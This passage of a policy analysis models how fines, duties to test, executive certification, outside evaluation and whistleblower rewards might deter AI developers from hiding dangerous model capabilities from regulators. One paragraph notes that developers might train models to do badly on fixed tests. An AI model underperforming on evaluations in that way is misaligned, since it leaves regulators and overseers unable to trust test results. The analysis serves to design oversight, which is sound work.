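The criminal laws on false statements and altered records already put individuals at risk of prison, and courts sent Volkswagen employees there. Gitau and colleagues point out that US law also allows up to ten years in prison for retaliating against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime. That law would not cover retaliation for most reports to Congress or within the company.

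Prosecutors must still prove what the individual knew. Executives may have concluded from the acquittal of Boeing's chief technical pilot that the chance of punishment is low, especially for people who put little in writing. Personal liability may also fall on the wrong person, such as a junior employee who sent the report rather than the manager who decided what to omit.

### Evidence on what deters companies

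Research on corporate crime does not show that larger penalties alone work well. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed 265 eligible studies of laws, punishments, inspections and other official measures. They calculated 25 average effects for different measures and types of offender. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but none was strong and only four were statistically significant.

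The table gives some of the average correlations from studies that compared offenders at one point in time. A positive number means the measure was associated with less offending, and 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Measure | Effect on individuals | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Punishments | 0.029 (11 results), not significant | 0.083 (10 results), not significant |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | 0.095 (2 results), significant | −0.061 (18 results), not significant |
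| Several measures together | 0.096 (5 results), significant | 0.114 (6 results), significant |

A separate group of eight results comparing companies under different regulatory policies showed a significant deterrent effect. The evidence on inspections therefore depends partly on how researchers measured them. Combinations of measures had the most consistent effect, but it was small, with a correlation of 0.114.

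In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey et al. (2016) reached similar conclusions from 80 results in 58 studies. Combined measures significantly and consistently deterred companies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant deterrent effect, and that effect was inconsistent. The confirmation is not fully independent, because Schell-Busey also co-wrote the 2014 review.

*In Search of Donald Campbell*, an essay on the 2016 results, argues that more frequent inspections seem particularly important because they make companies expect detection. This fits a common view among judges and lawyers, reported in Becker's essay, that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes, including robbery and car theft, that supported this view, but a company with a legal department may respond differently.

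The evidence on whether penalties deter individuals is particularly thin. Punishments had no consistent effect on individuals, and Simpson and colleagues could not evaluate whether laws deterred them. Some of the studies measured what people said they would do in an imaginary situation rather than what they actually did.

This evidence does not prove that large fines fail to deter. Simpson and colleagues warn that most of their averages rest on fewer than ten studies, many of which used weak methods. Fines for corporate crime have also often been smaller than the harm, so the research includes little evidence about a fine of $600 million. Still, it gives legislators a reason not to rely on raising the maximum fine without also raising the chance of discovery.

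In theory, a legislature could make up for rare detection with enormous fines. If the chance of a sanction were only 5%, the developer in the example would have to expect a fine of about $3.3 billion, or 17% of its yearly revenue, to be deterred. This approach is tempting because, in Becker's model, raising fines costs the state much less than hiring more investigators. But judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty seems excessive, and larger fines would make mistaken convictions much more damaging.

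### The incentive not to test

The main objection to punishing known falsehoods is that a developer can protect itself by learning less. A developer that tests thoroughly and finds a dangerous capability must accept a delay or risk a sanction for lying, while one that does not test can truthfully say it has found nothing.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a thorough test would reveal the capability. Testing and reporting honestly would cost it an average of $33 million in lost revenue, plus the expense of the test. If the law punished only statements the developer knew were false, it could save that money at no legal risk by skipping the test. A larger penalty for lying would not change this calculation, because a developer that skipped the test would not need to lie.

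A duty to test solves this more directly. If failing to test properly could bring a $600 million fine, about a 6% chance of being fined would outweigh the $33 million saving. A poor test may also be easier to discover than a hidden result, because a regulator can examine the methods in the developer's report. The AI Act imposes such a duty on providers of the most capable models, while SB 53 mostly lets the developer set the standard.

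The duty has to set a demanding enough standard. A fixed list of tests would be easy to check but would soon be out of date, and developers might train their models to do badly on those tests. A requirement to use "state-of-the-art" methods adapts to new techniques but leaves more room for argument. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum set of tests and asking each developer to use any stronger methods its own engineers routinely use.

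Negligence liability makes ignorance less useful as a defence, because an enforcer can ask what a reasonable developer would have discovered. Both Article 101 and SB 53's good-faith exception have this effect to some extent. Wilful blindness may also count as knowledge when a developer is nearly certain of what it would find. A developer that is 90% sure a test would reveal the capability stands to gain $150 million by skipping it, but it also leaves better evidence of its motive.

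An enforcer can treat a company's ignorance as part of the wrongdoing, as California does in its case against OpenAI. In the complaint, the state's Attorney General says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state presents this as evidence of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring.

**Protection for prompt correction** would cover a developer that reports honestly and later discovers a mistake. If it reported 30% in January and measured 55% in June, correcting the figure could look like admitting that the first report was false, so the developer might prefer to stay silent or avoid further tests. A law could remove this fear by exempting the original statement from penalties if it was honest and the developer corrected it within, say, 15 days of discovering the error.

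The protection should not cover deliberate lies. Otherwise a developer could conceal the capability during the launch, earn its $167 million and then correct the report without penalty. A developer that lied could still receive a lower penalty for confessing before anyone else discovered the lie, provided it gave up the gain. General Electric corrected its notification only after a third party had exposed the error, and it still had to pay a fine.

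### Defensive reporting

Strict penalties may also make honest developers say less. Suppose a careful developer that makes a precise claim has a 5% chance of understating its model's ability by mistake, and a 28% chance of paying $600 million if it does. The claim would cost it about $8.4 million on average. Its lawyers might replace "The model solved 30 of 100 tasks and could not complete the final step" with "The model may have capabilities that our tests did not detect".

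A vague sentence about a model's risks is almost always true, but it gives a regulator very little information. If every developer uses the same sentence about every model, readers cannot tell which models are dangerous. A developer might even exaggerate risks to protect itself, though not where reporting a higher risk would trigger a costly delay.

Vague reports can also put candid companies at a disadvantage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers' reports vary widely in detail, which can make some models falsely appear safer than others. A company that describes ten dangerous test results may look worse than one that describes none.

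This would defeat the purpose of SB 53's reports. The committee cited the experts whose advice shaped the bill. In explaining the need for disclosure, those experts had drawn a comparison with the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. A report that buried an important result among pages of general warnings could have much the same effect without containing a false sentence.

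Legislators can reduce the problem by excusing honest and reasonable mistakes, as SB 53 does, so that a precise statement carries little risk for a careful company. They can also require reports to include specific information, such as the highest score in each relevant test, the tools used and the number of attempts. A developer could still add warnings, but not in place of the figures.

### Comparing the reforms

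Higher fines, executive certification, outside evaluation and rewards each change a different part of the calculation. The table applies three of them to the developer with $20 billion in revenue, when only four employees know about the concealment. Under the table's assumptions, a reward would double each employee's chance of reporting to 4%, outside evaluators would have a 25% chance of discovering the capability before release, and any such discovery would lead to a fine.

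| Law | What it changes | Expected fine | Expected gain | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million penalty | Nothing | $0.14 million | $167 million | No |
| Fine of 3% of revenue | Size of the sanction | $83 million | $167 million | No |
| The same fine with a reward | Size, and the chance that someone reports | $105 million | $167 million | No |
| The same fine with outside evaluation | Size, the chance of discovery, and the gain | $212 million | $125 million | Yes |

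Different assumptions would give different answers. With 50 potential witnesses, the 3% fine would be enough without any other reform.

**Revenue-based fines** are the simplest change to a law such as SB 53, and the other reforms add little deterrence without a larger penalty. These fines also rise as a company grows. However, a start-up with a dangerous model may have almost no revenue. The AI Act addresses this with a fixed alternative limit of €15 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 instead limited fines to 10% of the cost of training. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the limit would have been $100 million, less than the gain in the example.

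**Executive certification** would make a senior manager sign a statement that a capability report is accurate. Since 2002, US law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports. Anyone who knowingly certifies a false one can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the act was wilful. An AI law could require the chief executive to certify that:

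- she had asked every testing team for its highest relevant result
- the report included those results or explained why it left them out
- nobody had told the teams to weaken or avoid a test.

This would add a personal risk to the company's financial one. Executives would probably demand written assurances from the people below them, which would make it harder for a company to claim that only a junior team knew about the 55% score. Those assurances would also be useful evidence if the report proved false.

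Prosecutors must still prove that an executive who certified a statement knew it was false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the founder of the healthcare company HealthSouth and the first chief executive tried under the 2002 certification law, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Certification could also encourage defensive reporting, unless the law protected executives who had made reasonable checks.

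**Mandatory outside evaluation** changes more of the developer's calculation than any other reform. If evaluators discover a capability before release, the developer loses the early sales and is more likely to be fined. Evaluators can also discover an ability that the developer avoided testing for, which neither a reward nor a larger fine for lying would achieve. Research on inspections gives this reform some support, though none of it concerns AI models.

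The result depends on the quality of the evaluation. If evaluators had only a 5% chance of finding the capability, the expected fine would be about $109 million and the expected gain $158 million, so concealment would pay again. A developer could reduce the chance of detection to that level by giving evaluators too little time or a weakened model. Evaluators therefore need enough access, as well as protection if they report the developer they test.

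**Rewards** work best when many employees know about the concealment and the fine is large enough to pay for a substantial award. In the example, doubling each employee's willingness to report raises the expected fine by $70 million if 50 people know, but by only $22 million if four do. If the developer never ran the test, employees have no hidden result to report, though they might still report that managers had forbidden the test if the law treated that as a violation.
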